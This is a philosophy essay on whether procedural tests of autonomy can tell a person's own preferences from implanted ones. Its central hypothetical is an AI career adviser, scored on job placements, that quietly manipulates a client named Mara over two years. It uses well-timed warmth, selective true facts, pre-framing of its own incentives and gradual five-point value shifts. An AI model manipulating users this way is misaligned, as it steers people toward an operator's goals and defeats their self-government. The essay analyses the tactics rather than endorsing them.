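# How a capable influencer could pass tests of whether a preference is a person's own

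## What procedural tests ask, and the influencer they must face

Personal autonomy means governing oneself by acting on desires and values that are in some sense one's own. The idea goes back to Plato and Kant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the modern debate began in the 1970s, when the American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin tried to work out which of a person's choices others ought to respect. Most answers since then are procedural tests, which depend on how a person holds or acquired a preference, not on what the preference is for. An influencer is a person, institution or AI system whose actions change what someone believes, wants or approves of. Skilled influencers are a hard case for all procedural tests, because a skilled enough one may be able to choose a preference for someone and produce it in a way that passes the test.

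### Why it matters whose preference it is

If a relative who wants the inheritance spent a year producing a patient's refusal of surgery, a doctor who accepts that refusal is really deferring to the relative rather than the patient. Christman (1991) argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* that almost any judgment of someone's welfare or moral status assumes that the person's preferences are their own, as does the value people put on political freedom. The same assumption supports the usual objection to paternalism, which is interference with people against their will for their own good.

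A test can't require freedom from all influence, because nobody would pass it; as Christman says, no person is self-made. It has to distinguish between influences, and checking for threats and lies isn't enough. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter from a book on algorithmic systems, describes an employer who values a worker so much in her present role that he keeps promoting her equally qualified colleagues instead. In time she decides that management jobs are unattractive anyway. He hasn't threatened her or lied to her, yet her preference looks like a response to her lack of options. Philosophers agree on the extreme cases, brainwashing and addiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports no consensus on what these do to a person's self-government.

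Most philosophers in this debate resist judging by a preference's content whether it is a person's own, for example by saying that anyone who wants to live in servitude must have got the idea from somebody else. People disagree about what is worth wanting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) warns that a test with values built in may reserve autonomy for ways of life that a particular theory finds acceptable. Such a test would also weaken the barrier to paternalism. A content-neutral test allows that a bad choice can be the person's own, but if its badness counted as evidence that it wasn't, anyone who wanted to overrule the choice would only have to argue that it was bad.

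### The tests

The terms "first-order desire" and "second-order desire" come from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or practise the violin. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a particular desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but has no wish to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but he lacks what matters more to Frankfurt, a second-order volition, which is the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves one to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has one. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. If he takes the drug anyway, his craving has moved him against his will.

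Frankfurt's endorsement test follows from this. A desire is a person's own when the person identifies with it, that is, accepts it without reservation as what moves them. Its cause is irrelevant: Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, holds that people make attitudes their own by taking responsibility for them, whoever produced those attitudes, and he calls the resulting unity of the will "purely structural". (Frankfurt offered a theory of free will. Writers on autonomy took it over, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out.)

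In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) requires not only that a person identify with their motives but also that the process of identifying meet constraints of its own, a condition he calls procedural independence. No influence may make that process "in some way alien to the individual", as Vice (1999) quotes him in *Personal Autonomy*. In Dworkin's *Epilogue* to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), hypnotic suggestion and deception fail the condition, while true information and rational inquiry meet it. He adds that we think of someone else as responsible for the person's reasoning and conclusions in the first two cases but not in the other two. He lists a better account of this difference as perhaps the most pressing unfinished work in his theory.

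Christman's test is a historical condition: it concerns how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the 1991 version, which has three parts:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended.
- This lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- The reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

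Christman later moved the emphasis from resistance to alienation. The newer version requires that a person who reflected critically and at length on a value, including how they came to hold it, would not find it incompatible with their sense of who they are.

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to change one's mind or conduct when the reasons change. Some philosophers argue that people govern themselves only if their motives, or the processes behind those motives, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia associates this view with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Dana Nelkin and Susan Wolf, and distinguishes it from a related view that requires only sound inferences from what people already believe and want. Someone with badly mistaken beliefs could meet this second requirement but fail the first.

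The label "procedural" fits some of these views only loosely. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, reserves it for Dworkin, Christman and Mele, and calls Frankfurt's view structural because it concerns how a person's attitudes are arranged at one time. Wolf requires that people be able to tell right from wrong, which is a substantive condition, meaning a requirement on the content of someone's values or on their grasp of what is in fact valuable. Paul Benson has proposed a weaker requirement, that people regard themselves as worthy to act.

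Relational conditions concern a person's position among other people. The philosopher Marina Oshana describes a wife who has no say in her household's important decisions, but who chooses this subservient life, has reflected on it and finds it wholly satisfying. Oshana denies that the wife is autonomous, because others hold the power over how she lives. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes this kind of claim, that social standing is part of autonomy, from the weaker claim that good relationships help to cause it. Few defenders of procedural tests would dispute the weaker claim.

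### Everyday manipulation, reprogramming and the ground between

Philosophers have mostly tried these tests on one of two kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the everyday kind with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his option, or make her doubt her judgment so that she relies on his. Each tactic aims at a single decision. Tonya may regret the result, but she is still recognisably the same person, with the same values.

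In global manipulation, the kind discussed in the literature on free will, a neurosurgeon, a supernatural being or a programme of brainwashing rewrites all or most of someone's mental states. Philosophers use such cases mainly to argue about determinism. The argument is that the victim seems unfree, and a person whose every state has causes outside their control seems to be in a similar position, so determinism would leave nobody free. The Stanford Encyclopedia's manipulation entry says that few people have explored how the two kinds of manipulation relate, and names only two who have.

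A capable influencer falls in the gap. It uses Irving's methods or milder ones: conversation, encouragement, and choosing what to mention and when. But it has patience that Irving lacks, knows its target in detail, and can watch what works and adjust. Over months it might change what someone wants in one part of life, whether they approve of wanting it, and how they reason about it, without changing the rest of their character. None of this requires hypnosis or subliminal messages, whose power popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate.

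Intuitions about the two familiar kinds of influencer don't carry over easily to a capable one. The surgeon's victim seems unfree partly because little of the earlier person survives, but most of the earlier person survives two years with a capable influencer. Tonya seems free partly because Irving's influence on her is narrow and brief. An influencer that also shapes what she approves of removes some of what she would have used to notice and resist it.

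### The argument

1. Whether a preference passes a procedural test depends on certain features of the person: approval of the preference, the way the preference or the approval came about, or the capacity to respond to reasons.
2. A sufficiently capable influencer can bring those features about, or leave them intact.
3. It can do so while choosing which preference the person ends up with.
4. So the fact that a preference passes does not show that it is the person's own.

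The first premise is close to a definition. The second is easiest to accept for tests that ask about endorsement. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that moving up to higher-order desires guarantees nothing, since those desires may themselves be products of indoctrination. Frankfurt himself grants the possibility, as he sees no incoherence in the idea that some other agency is responsible for a person's having a free will. Dworkin's and Christman's tests are harder to pass because they were written to exclude particular methods, so an influencer has to find a method they allow. With a test of reasons-responsiveness, the influencer may not have to install anything, because it can leave the person's capacity to respond to reasons intact and control which reasons the person meets.

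The third premise separates this influencer from a good teacher. Teachers also help to produce people who approve of their own values and can defend them, but they don't ordinarily decide which values a pupil ends up with, and many are pleased when the result is unexpected. The influencer in the argument steers, choosing its influence because it moves the target towards an outcome the influencer favours. On the strongest reading of the premise, it could have led the same person to any of several outcomes, and the person would have passed the tests in each case.

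The step to the conclusion is easiest to see if one treats a test as evidence. Suppose that 90% of people's own preferences pass some test and only 10% of implanted ones do. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that the preference is the person's own to 90%. Now add an influencer that gets implanted preferences through 90% of the time. A pass leaves the probability at 50%, exactly where it started. (The figures are invented; the point is that a test loses its value as the two pass rates approach each other.)

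A defender of endorsement can reject this framing. On Frankfurt's account, identifying with a desire is what makes it one's own, not a symptom of some deeper kind of ownership. An implanted preference that passes the test is therefore the person's own preference with an unusual cause, and the critic's conclusion doesn't follow. To answer this, the critic needs an independent reason to think that something is missing when another party has chosen the outcome. Much of the disagreement among the main views is about whether such a reason exists and what it is.

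### Mara and her adviser

Mara wants to be a musician. For two years she discusses her plans with an AI adviser, whose operator scores it on whether clients take jobs with a partner firm and keep them. By the end she wants such a job, and when she thinks it over she approves of wanting it. A client who takes a job and regrets it will leave, so the adviser scores best when its clients develop a lasting desire for the job. This scoring can lead the adviser to change what clients approve of without anyone instructing it to.

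The example has three versions, and Mara's final state of mind is the same in all of them.

- **Version A.** The adviser shapes her desires and her approval of them. It might raise the subject of money on the evenings after a bad rehearsal, grow warmer when she sounds practical, and help her towards a picture of herself in which giving up music was part of growing up.
- **Version B.** The adviser offers only true and relevant reasons, such as what most musicians earn and what the job would let her do. There are far more of these than two years of conversation can hold, and it selects the ones that tend to bring clients to the firm.
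- **Version C.** The adviser has the same influence over her as in A, but its operator scores it on her later wellbeing. It steers her towards the job because it predicts that she will do well there.

The endorsement test gives the same result in all three cases, because Mara's attitude to her own desire is the same in each. Christman's condition could in principle distinguish A from C, because Mara might resist a process that serves a firm but accept one that serves her. Dworkin's gloss seems to distinguish A from B, but the adviser in A may never say anything false, and it isn't clear how similar well-timed warmth is to hypnotic suggestion.

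Version B is more awkward for him because he relies on two signs of independence that normally occur together: the person has reasoned from true information, and nobody else is responsible for the conclusion. In this version, Mara has reasoned from true information, but the adviser selected her conclusion before she began.

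## The view that present endorsement is enough

Frankfurt wouldn't see it as a problem that Mara's desire for the job passes his test in all three versions of her story. His position is easier to defend than it looks from the example.

### The case for ignoring origins

In his 1971 paper, which Watson (1982) reprints in *Free Will*, Frankfurt compares the unwilling addict with two others who have the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. One, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The other, the willing addict, is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict's will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But he also thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own. A theory based only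 on the causes of the craving would have to treat the three men alike.

The comparison shows that causes aren't all that matters, which is weaker than showing that they are irrelevant. Frankfurt argues for the stronger claim in his later lectures, against Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. If a man spent his twenties cultivating a cruel streak, then renounced it and now fights it conscientiously, Frankfurt would hold him responsible for having produced the streak, but not for its persistence or for what he does if it overpowers him. He treats acceptance as enough, so an inherited trait can also be a person's own. This suits people as they are, because a theory that required people to have created their own preferences would imply that nobody's preferences are their own.

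The view also leaves people free to value what they like. Frankfurt goes further than he needs to and denies that anything is important in itself. He argues that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so one must already know which differences are important. He thinks only what the person actually cares about can break this circle. A baseball fan who cares who wins the batting title doesn't have to show that the title is worth caring about. Many people will reject this claim about importance, but they can still keep the test. Either way, Mara's musician friends can't prove that the desire for the job isn't hers by arguing that music is the better life.

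### What gives a second-order desire its authority

Suppose Mara wants the job and also wants to be moved by that desire. The second desire is just one more desire, and it's not obvious why it should have more authority than the first. The philosopher Gary Watson objected early on that higher-order desires are "simply further desires", with no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn. If a third desire has to supply that authority, a fourth must authorise the third, and so on without end, which is known as the regress problem. According to *Disputing Autonomy*, the structural and procedural approaches are two different responses to this problem. Frankfurt responded by continuing to look for an answer in the person's present state of mind.

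In Frankfurt's first attempt, someone who identifies decisively with a desire makes a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question. Watson replied that this merely forbids the next question. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces the two later attempts. In the earlier of these, Frankfurt compared identification to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the result, but stopping isn't arbitrary once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person is wholehearted when no conflict remains about which desire should move them.

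The last attempt, from 1992, relies on satisfaction, which Frankfurt defines as the absence of any tendency to change one's psychic condition. Satisfaction requires no further belief, feeling or act of approval, so there is no new attitude to authorise and the regress stops.

I think that works as an answer to the regress, but it has a price.

Peeters, following the philosopher David Velleman, objects that depression and boredom can also leave someone with no tendency to change. Frankfurt seems prepared to accept this, since in his lectures he counts "weary resignation" as one way of consenting to one's own attitudes. Sarah Buss, as Weimer (2014) reports in *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation*, sees a dilemma in requiring endorsement. Forming any intention involves endorsing the action in some minimal sense, so everything people do on purpose meets a weak requirement. A strong requirement,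 endorsement without reservation, denies autonomy to anyone who makes a hard choice with regret. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, add that ambivalence sometimes makes a person's life go better. This matters for Mara because her doubts about giving up music might make her reconsider, yet the test counts their disappearance in the preference's favour.

### How the adviser gets Mara through

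In version A, the adviser has to change three things about Mara, and a fourth makes the result last.

1. **The desire.** At the start Mara wants to play, and wants that desire to move her. The adviser's well-timed talk of money makes a salaried job look like relief. If it stopped here, Mara would resemble the unwilling addict, drawn to something she disapproves of wanting, and Frankfurt's test would rightly fail the new desire.
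2. **The approval.** The adviser's warmth and its talk of growing up bring her to want the desire for the job to be the one that moves her. But she is still torn, because part of her approves of the old ambition too. She passes the 1971 test on some days and not on others.
3. **The conflict.** When she misses playing, the adviser treats the feeling as nostalgia, which everyone has and nobody needs to act on. Frankfurt describes how people disown a desire by giving it no place at all among their priorities, and his example is a father who finds in himself a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. Mara comes to treat her wish to play in a milder version of the same way. She is now wholehearted.
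4. **The caring.** For Frankfurt, caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it, and being disposed to refresh the desire if it fades. Once Mara cares about the job in this sense, she does the maintenance herself and the adviser can stop.

The test would catch an influencer who managed only the first step, and many human influencers manage no more than that. But satisfaction, the notion that stops the regress, also makes the third step easier. The theory no longer requires a final, authoritative act of approval, so the adviser only has to leave Mara with no inclination to reconsider.

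A third level wouldn't help much. Suppose the test also required Mara to want to be someone who approves of wanting the job. Her picture of herself as grown up already gives her that attitude, and if it didn't, the adviser could influence it by the same means. Frankfurt's arithmetic example shows the difficulty. Adding a column again is a good check when the errors are independent, but if someone has tampered with the calculator, the results will agree no matter how many times you add it.

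Coherence views ask whether a preference fits with the rest of what a person believes, wants and values, rather than whether a higher-order desire endorses it. This test is harder for an influencer to pass. Mara has friends who play, a low opinion of offices and a memory of why she took up music, and the adviser has to change these to fit the outcome or find an outcome that already fits them. It probably couldn't turn her into an arms dealer without changing so much else that she or her friends would notice. But her existing values are consistent with several lives, including performing, teaching and a steady job with music at weekends, and a coherence test gives no basis for choosing between them. People also do some of the adjusting themselves, revising minor attitudes to fit a major one that has changed. Even a complete replacement of someone's values can be fully coherent, as in Mele's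 example of Beth, who is given all of another woman's values. A coherence requirement therefore makes the influencer's task longer and rules out some outcomes, but the adviser could in principle meet it, especially if its developers had trained it on clients' endorsement.

### Frankfurt's reply, and Cyr's

Frankfurt anticipated a case like this in 1971. In a footnote, he supposes that somebody has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and says that this person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick two switches at the same moment, either of which would turn on the light. Each is fully responsible for the light, though not solely responsible. Frankfurt went further in a later reply to John Martin Fischer, which Cyr (2018) quotes in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. There he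 says that if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, that person is morally responsible for the choices it leads to. He adds that circumstances beyond our control shape everybody, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or "the deliberate manipulative designs of other human agents".

This lets him say more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He can fully blame the operator for steering Mara and still hold her fully responsible if she takes the job and abandons her band mid-tour.

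Responsibility isn't quite the same question as ownership, though. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr report Fischer's suggestion that when a manipulated person seems unfree, we are responding to their lost autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. If Fischer is right, Frankfurt could win the argument about blame without settling whether the preference is Mara's own. But Frankfurt makes a claim about autonomy too. In a passage the survey quotes about people who act to gain a benefit or escape an injury, he says that how autonomous their choices are doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that led to them.

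Cyr defends the view using a case adapted from Mele, in which psychologists secretly replace a kind woman's values with a killer's overnight. When she wakes, she approves of her new desire to kill a neighbour, and acts on it. Most people want to say that she isn't free. Cyr argues that everyone's life as an agent has a start, so anyone's first free act must come from a character they had no control over. If that lack of control ruled out freedom, nobody could begin to be free, because control over today's character would require free control at some earlier time, and so on back before birth. So the same lack of control can't, by itself, rule out freedom for the woman. Cyr also doesn't think the psychologists' secrecy matters, since ordinary people don't know exactly what produced their characters either.

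He softens the conclusion by treating freedom as a matter of degree. In his view, the woman is still free, but less so than other adults because she has less control over what she is like. Ordinary life provides some support for this. Michael McKenna, whom De Marco and Cyr discuss, points to new parents and religious converts, some of whom change radically without having foreseen or controlled the change. Few people conclude that a convert's faith is not the convert's own.

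Cyr's idea of degrees fits Mara less well than it fits his own example. He expects a person to become freer as they evaluate and reshape the character they started with. Mara spends two years doing this with the adviser's help, so she appears to be becoming freer, but the adviser is changing how she evaluates her character.

### Whether it matters that someone had a goal

Cyr's argument shows that a person can be free without having controlled their own starting character. It doesn't follow that a person can be free while somebody else controls it, and the parallel between manipulated and ordinary people depends on treating the two cases as the same. Frankfurt says in his lectures that causes "indifferent to our interests and wishes" might happen to produce a harmonious will. Genes, weather and most of history are indifferent in this way, but the adviser constantly responds to Mara's wishes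 because it has to change them.

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Gideon Yaffe's attempt to say what a designer adds. Yaffe compares two people who grow up confined in a dark room and become docile, one because a captor wants him docile and the other through misfortune. If the unlucky one had begun to develop differently, he would have turned out differently. If the captor's prisoner had, the captor would have noticed and put him back on course, so that for the prisoner, in Yaffe's phrase, "fewer lives are available". The same is true of Mara. Suppose that in the eighth month she becomes interested in teaching music. Without the adviser, that interest might have faded or become her career. The adviser instead treats it as a deviation and spends the next few weeks of conversation correcting it.

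There are good objections to treating this as the whole explanation. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a kind woman whom a freak electromagnetic storm turns into a killer overnight. Many people think she isn't responsible either, even though no one designed her. A manipulator might die right after the operation, leaving nobody to correct the victim's course, yet the victim seems no freer. However, a manipulator who could predict everything might have done all the correcting in advance. In an older example of Frankfurt's, a neuroscientist stands ready to make a man choose a certain way but never needs to, because the man chooses that way on his own. The man seems responsible, so readiness to intervene can't be enough to remove responsibility.

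These cases are strong evidence against the claim that only a designer can undermine responsibility, but much weaker evidence about whose preference others are respecting when they defer to Mara. A doctor who follows the wishes of a patient like Natalie may worry about the woman she used to be, but isn't carrying out anyone else's plan. People who defer to Mara's choice are also helping the partner firm fill a vacancy, and they would very likely be helping it fill the same one if she had started with somewhat different ambitions. They learn less about Mara from her preference than they would if its causes had not been aimed at a particular result.

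So the designer matters, for at least one of the reasons people care about ownership. The difference from parents and teachers is one of degree, since they have goals too but mostly lack the means to get exactly what they aim for. Frankfurt could still answer that this is a complaint against the firm, and that Mara's relation to her own desire has not changed. He would be right about that relation, but the dispute is over whether it is all that people want to know about when they ask if the preference is hers.

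### Deliberation in place of endorsement

Weimer tries to keep the attractive parts of Frankfurt's approach while basing autonomy on something harder to fake. In his theory, an intention is autonomous when the person's own capacity for rational reflection produced it. That capacity needs no approval from a higher level, because having it is part of what makes someone a rationally reflective being. He calls it an "unmoved mover" of autonomy, meaning that it confers autonomy on other things regardless of its own history.

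The capacity doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to include some ability to notice when reflection is needed. Otherwise a person who deliberated only at fixed hours, or on the toss of a coin, would qualify despite leaving most of the important decisions in their life unexamined. Unreflective actions can still derive autonomy from attitudes the person reflected on earlier.

Weimer's theory handles some manipulation better than a theory based on endorsement does. Weimer imagines a mad scientist who implants both an irrational way of making decisions and a belief that there is good reason to keep using it. The victim is satisfied with the procedure, so a theory based on satisfaction has to count the resulting decisions as autonomous, while Weimer's does not. Weimer also denies that an intention is autonomous if someone implants it directly. But if the scientist implants a capacity for good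 reasoning and the victim uses it to form an intention of her own, Weimer counts that intention as autonomous.

A crude adviser would fail this test. If Mara's liking for the job were only a conditioned association between bad rehearsals and money, and she had applied without thinking, a defender of the theory could say that something other than her reflection had produced the intention. But in version A she thinks about the job often and at length, with her ability to reason intact. The adviser has changed the material she reasons with, including how tempting the job feels, what she takes adulthood to involve, and which memories come to mind. Even if the first pull towards the job came from conditioning, an intention she forms by reflecting on the job is at least partly autonomous on Weimer's view, and more so once she has reflected on the pull itself.

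The requirement to notice when reflection is needed doesn't stop the adviser either. Weimer asks people to respond to evidence they could reasonably recognise, and well-timed warmth from a helpful adviser isn't obviously evidence of anything. He also can't appeal to the fact that Mara's musical ambitions came first, because he rejects Robert Noggle's proposal to protect a person's first stable self against later implants. He agrees with a critic that nothing important can depend on which set of desires came first.

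Weimer says he wants an account of the autonomy that accountability requires, and for that purpose his verdict on Mara may well be correct. She thought about the job and took it, and she can answer for that choice. But on his theory, it doesn't matter where her reflective capacities came from, only whether she used them adequately. An adviser that leaves those capacities alone and supplies the material she reflects on can therefore pass Weimer's test as well as Frankfurt's.

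## The view that a preference needs the right history

Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has thought carefully for years about how she wants to live, and she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers who erase Beth's competing values overnight and give her Ann's. The next day, Beth stays late at the office to review a manuscript, and like Ann, she wants to be there.

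The case comes from Mele. Cyr explains in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* why it is a problem for anyone who looks only at a person's present state of mind. Such a test gives the same result for Ann and Beth, so if Ann's values are her own and Beth's aren't, the difference must lie in how they came to have them. Frankfurt rejects historical conditions, so he has to treat the two women alike.

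The strength of the example depends on how widely people share the intuition. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, ran three experiments on cases of manipulation and concluded that ordinary thinking is historical "to some extent". The intuition also isn't just sympathy for victims. Wenzel reports in *Manipulated Agents* that Mele withholds blame from a good woman whom manipulators have turned bad for a day, and praise from a bad man whom they have turned good. Some philosophers still resist the intuition. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends the view that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible. But even Cyr, who thinks a bad history can only reduce responsibility, counts Beth as less responsible for what she did that evening than Ann is for what she did.

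### Christman's two versions

A desire passes Christman's 1991 test if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. The person's reflection must also be minimally rational and free of inhibition and self-deception. Beth's desire fails because she would have tried to stop the brainwashers if she had watched them at work.

Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, uses this test to separate kinds of advertising that many critics treat alike. In one example, Maya's social media sites show her stories and ads that play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. In another, Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wider range of views, but he keeps to a few partisan outlets. The site then shows him ads that subtly link wide reading with sex appeal. He starts reading more widely and believes he does so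 only because he enjoys the articles. In both cases, the sites work on motives the user isn't aware of. Maya would have resisted if she had understood what was happening, but Ricardo might not have, since the site was helping him do what he had said he wanted to do.

Aylsworth thinks most advertising still fails the test, because people don't usually want someone to plant desires in them for profit. The same reasoning counts more against version A of Mara's story than against version C, which gives the test an advantage over endorsement.

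Christman was not satisfied with the 1991 version. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", since irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done. For example, what Mara would have resisted may depend on how the evening's rehearsal went. He also notes that people's opinion of a trait can differ from their opinion of how they got it. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate what a bad-tempered teacher put them through to learn it.

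His later version, which Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, quotes from a 2009 book, makes the value itself the object of judgment and treats its history as information. It applies to a person's basic values and commitments, and has five parts:

1. The person is competent to form effective intentions to act on the value.
2. They have the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on their other basic motives.
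3. We imagine them reflecting on it at length, under a variety of conditions, with an adequate description of how it came about.
4. They would not then be alienated from it, which would mean both feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of their life.
5. Nothing distorts the reflection we are imagining.

The pianist can now keep his love of playing. However, Quante points out that Christman sometimes seems to exclude only alienation so deep that people cannot present a settled sense of themselves to others. On that reading, Mara could miss music badly and still pass, so the adviser could skip removing her doubts, a step that Frankfurt's test required.

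A good history may not be enough either. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes another of Mele's characters, an addiction specialist called Alice who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous but finds she can't stop. She chose to develop the craving, but she no longer controls whether she has it. Mele therefore wants a condition on the present as well as the past.

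The two versions of Christman's test also depend on the person's reactions at different times, and an influencer can exploit either choice. The 1991 version uses the reactions of the person as they were while the desire was developing, and the later version uses those of the person as they are now.

### Making the target approve of the process

Weimer doubts that the later version can handle cases like Ann and Beth, because a person reacts to the history of their values with the mind they have now. If Beth learns what the dean did, she may be furious with him. But she now cares about philosophy more than anything the brainwashers removed, so she may also conclude that he did her a favour, and the work will fit her idea of a good life. Weimer notes that a manipulator needn't damage the victim's capacity for self-reflection. If the implanted values are central enough, the victim will mostly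 use them to judge everything else and will seldom question them.

Mara's adviser could do something similar by milder means. It has to prepare her to learn that its operator scored it on placements and that it chose its timing and tone accordingly. On Aylsworth's reasoning, most people would object to this. So over the two years the adviser encourages her to think of good advice as coaching, in which the coach picks the right moment, says what works and gets paid for results. Early on, it casually mentions the operator's interest and points out, truthfully, that clients who hate their jobs are no use to anyone. When somebody eventually gives Mara the full history, she has already heard a friendly version and formed an opinion of it, and she says she needed the push.

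The five conditions don't rule this out. She knows how her desire came about, she reasons competently about it, and she isn't alienated from it. The adviser has influenced what she thinks of the facts without tricking her about them.

This won't work on everybody. Some people would object to being steered however pleasantly anyone described it, and raising the subject might make Mara suspicious. Christman's later test is therefore harder to pass than Frankfurt's, because the adviser needs Mara to approve of an accurate history of the desire as well as the desire itself. But more time and a better knowledge of Mara would help the adviser do this.

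A defender might want someone other than the present Mara to do the imagined reflecting. Quante sees a dilemma in choosing the standards for that reflection. If they are the person's own, they include any changes the influencer has made to them. If they are general standards of what it would be plausible to accept, the test loses the connection with the person's character and biography that it was meant to have. The obvious remaining candidate is Mara as she was before she met the adviser.

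### Eight steps of five points

The earlier Mara would probably be dismayed by how things turned out. Her dismay seems relevant to the 1991 test, which depends on what she would have resisted at the time. But that time spans two years, and Mara changes during it.

Put her values on a scale from 0, where only music matters to her, to 100, where only a secure income does. She starts at 10 and the adviser wants her at 50. Suppose that at any moment she approves of a change that leaves her within 5 points of her present values, and resists anything larger. If the adviser tried to move her the whole way at once, she would resist, because the jump is 40 points. So it moves her 5 points every three months:

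10 → 15 → 20 → 25 → 30 → 35 → 40 → 45 → 50

Mara can attend to every one of these steps, and nothing inhibits her reflection. Each time, she judges the change by the values she has then, finds it reasonable and doesn't resist. After eight steps she has reached 50, a position she would have rejected at the start. She also passes the later version of the test, as long as the full story doesn't alienate her, because she now accepts that position.

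Making Mara more cautious only slows the adviser down. If she tolerated changes of just 1 point, it would need forty steps, or about one every two and a half weeks. She would have approved of a 5-point step towards music just as readily. The adviser chose 50, but it could have led her almost anywhere on the scale with her approval at every stage.

The figures are invented, and real values don't lie along a line. Real people also notice trends, so when Mara was at 30 on the scale, she might remember being at 10 and wonder where the changes were leading. The adviser would have to keep her from seeing the steps as a series. But people are often poor at noticing gradual change in themselves, and their friends are changing too.

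One response is to limit the total change. Mara, now at 50 on the scale, is 40 points from where she began, so she would fail. But so would a musician who moves from 10 to 50 because she has had a child and is tired of touring, and her younger self might have been just as dismayed. If the test measures change from people's original values, many preferences they develop as they grow up would not count as their own. Comparing Mara with how she would have developed if the adviser had done nothing might separate the two cases, but that baseline has its own problems.

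Mele's own condition has a similar gap. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) restates a set of circumstances in which someone isn't responsible for an action. Roughly, the person was responsible for their long-standing values, which ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, until very recent manipulation "suddenly and radically transformed" those values without the person's consent. The new values either leave the person unable to do otherwise, as firm convictions can, or supply their only motives for doing otherwise. The condition fits cases like Beth's well but doesn't cover Mara's, because her values changed slowly and had never ruled out wanting a job. Mele doesn't say this is the only way to lose responsibility, so he can still deny that Mara is responsible, but he would need a different argument.

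### Can the test exclude bad influences without a theory of manipulation?

The obvious fix is to tighten the requirement that nothing distort or inhibit reflection, so that it excludes what the adviser does. Dworkin's procedural independence has the same purpose. But it is hard to say which influences such a requirement should exclude.

The simplest answer is a list of what the history must not include. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, the obstructions that Dworkin's approach rules out include psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and "unacceptable social conditioning". The entry adds that such a theory must spell these out. To apply the list to Mara, one must already know whether the adviser manipulated her or whether its conditioning was unacceptable, and those are the questions that made the test necessary. Hyun's definition has the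 same problem, since it makes a history free of coercion and manipulation part of what "authentic" means. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, stipulates that an imaginary agent called Artemis has the right kind of history, which is fine in a thought experiment but can't be done for Mara.

On what De Marco and Cyr call bypassing views, a manipulated person's attitudes are a problem because they arose in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for control over their mental life. In Mele's version, as Weimer describes it, these capacities include assessing and revising one's values rationally, and identifying with values after informed reflection. Mele adds that the bypassing must leave the person practically unable to shed the attitude. Bypassing views are progress because they explain what happened to Beth without presupposing that it was manipulation.

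It doesn't clearly apply to Mara, who used these capacities at every step and could probably shed her desire for the job if she came to think badly of it. Some of the adviser's influence does bypass her reflection, such as its warmth when she sounds practical, but a friend's warmth does that too. In an example from Aylsworth, Samantha goes to a hypnotist to stop smoking after everything else has failed, and she is glad that the hypnotist bypasses her reasoning. If every influence of this kind made a preference alien, few preferences would be anyone's own, so defenders of the view who want to rule out only the objectionable influences still have to explain what makes them objectionable.

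A more promising approach would be to assess the quality of the reflection directly, by asking whether Mara can follow an argument, notice when she contradicts herself, remember relevant facts and imagine alternatives. This test needs no theory of manipulation, and it would count drugs, exhaustion and panic as distorting. But the adviser can pass this test as it passed Weimer's, by leaving her abilities alone and choosing the material she uses them on. Calling that choice a distortion requires a standard for an undistorted selection, and the standard can't be hearing everything, because nobody has time.

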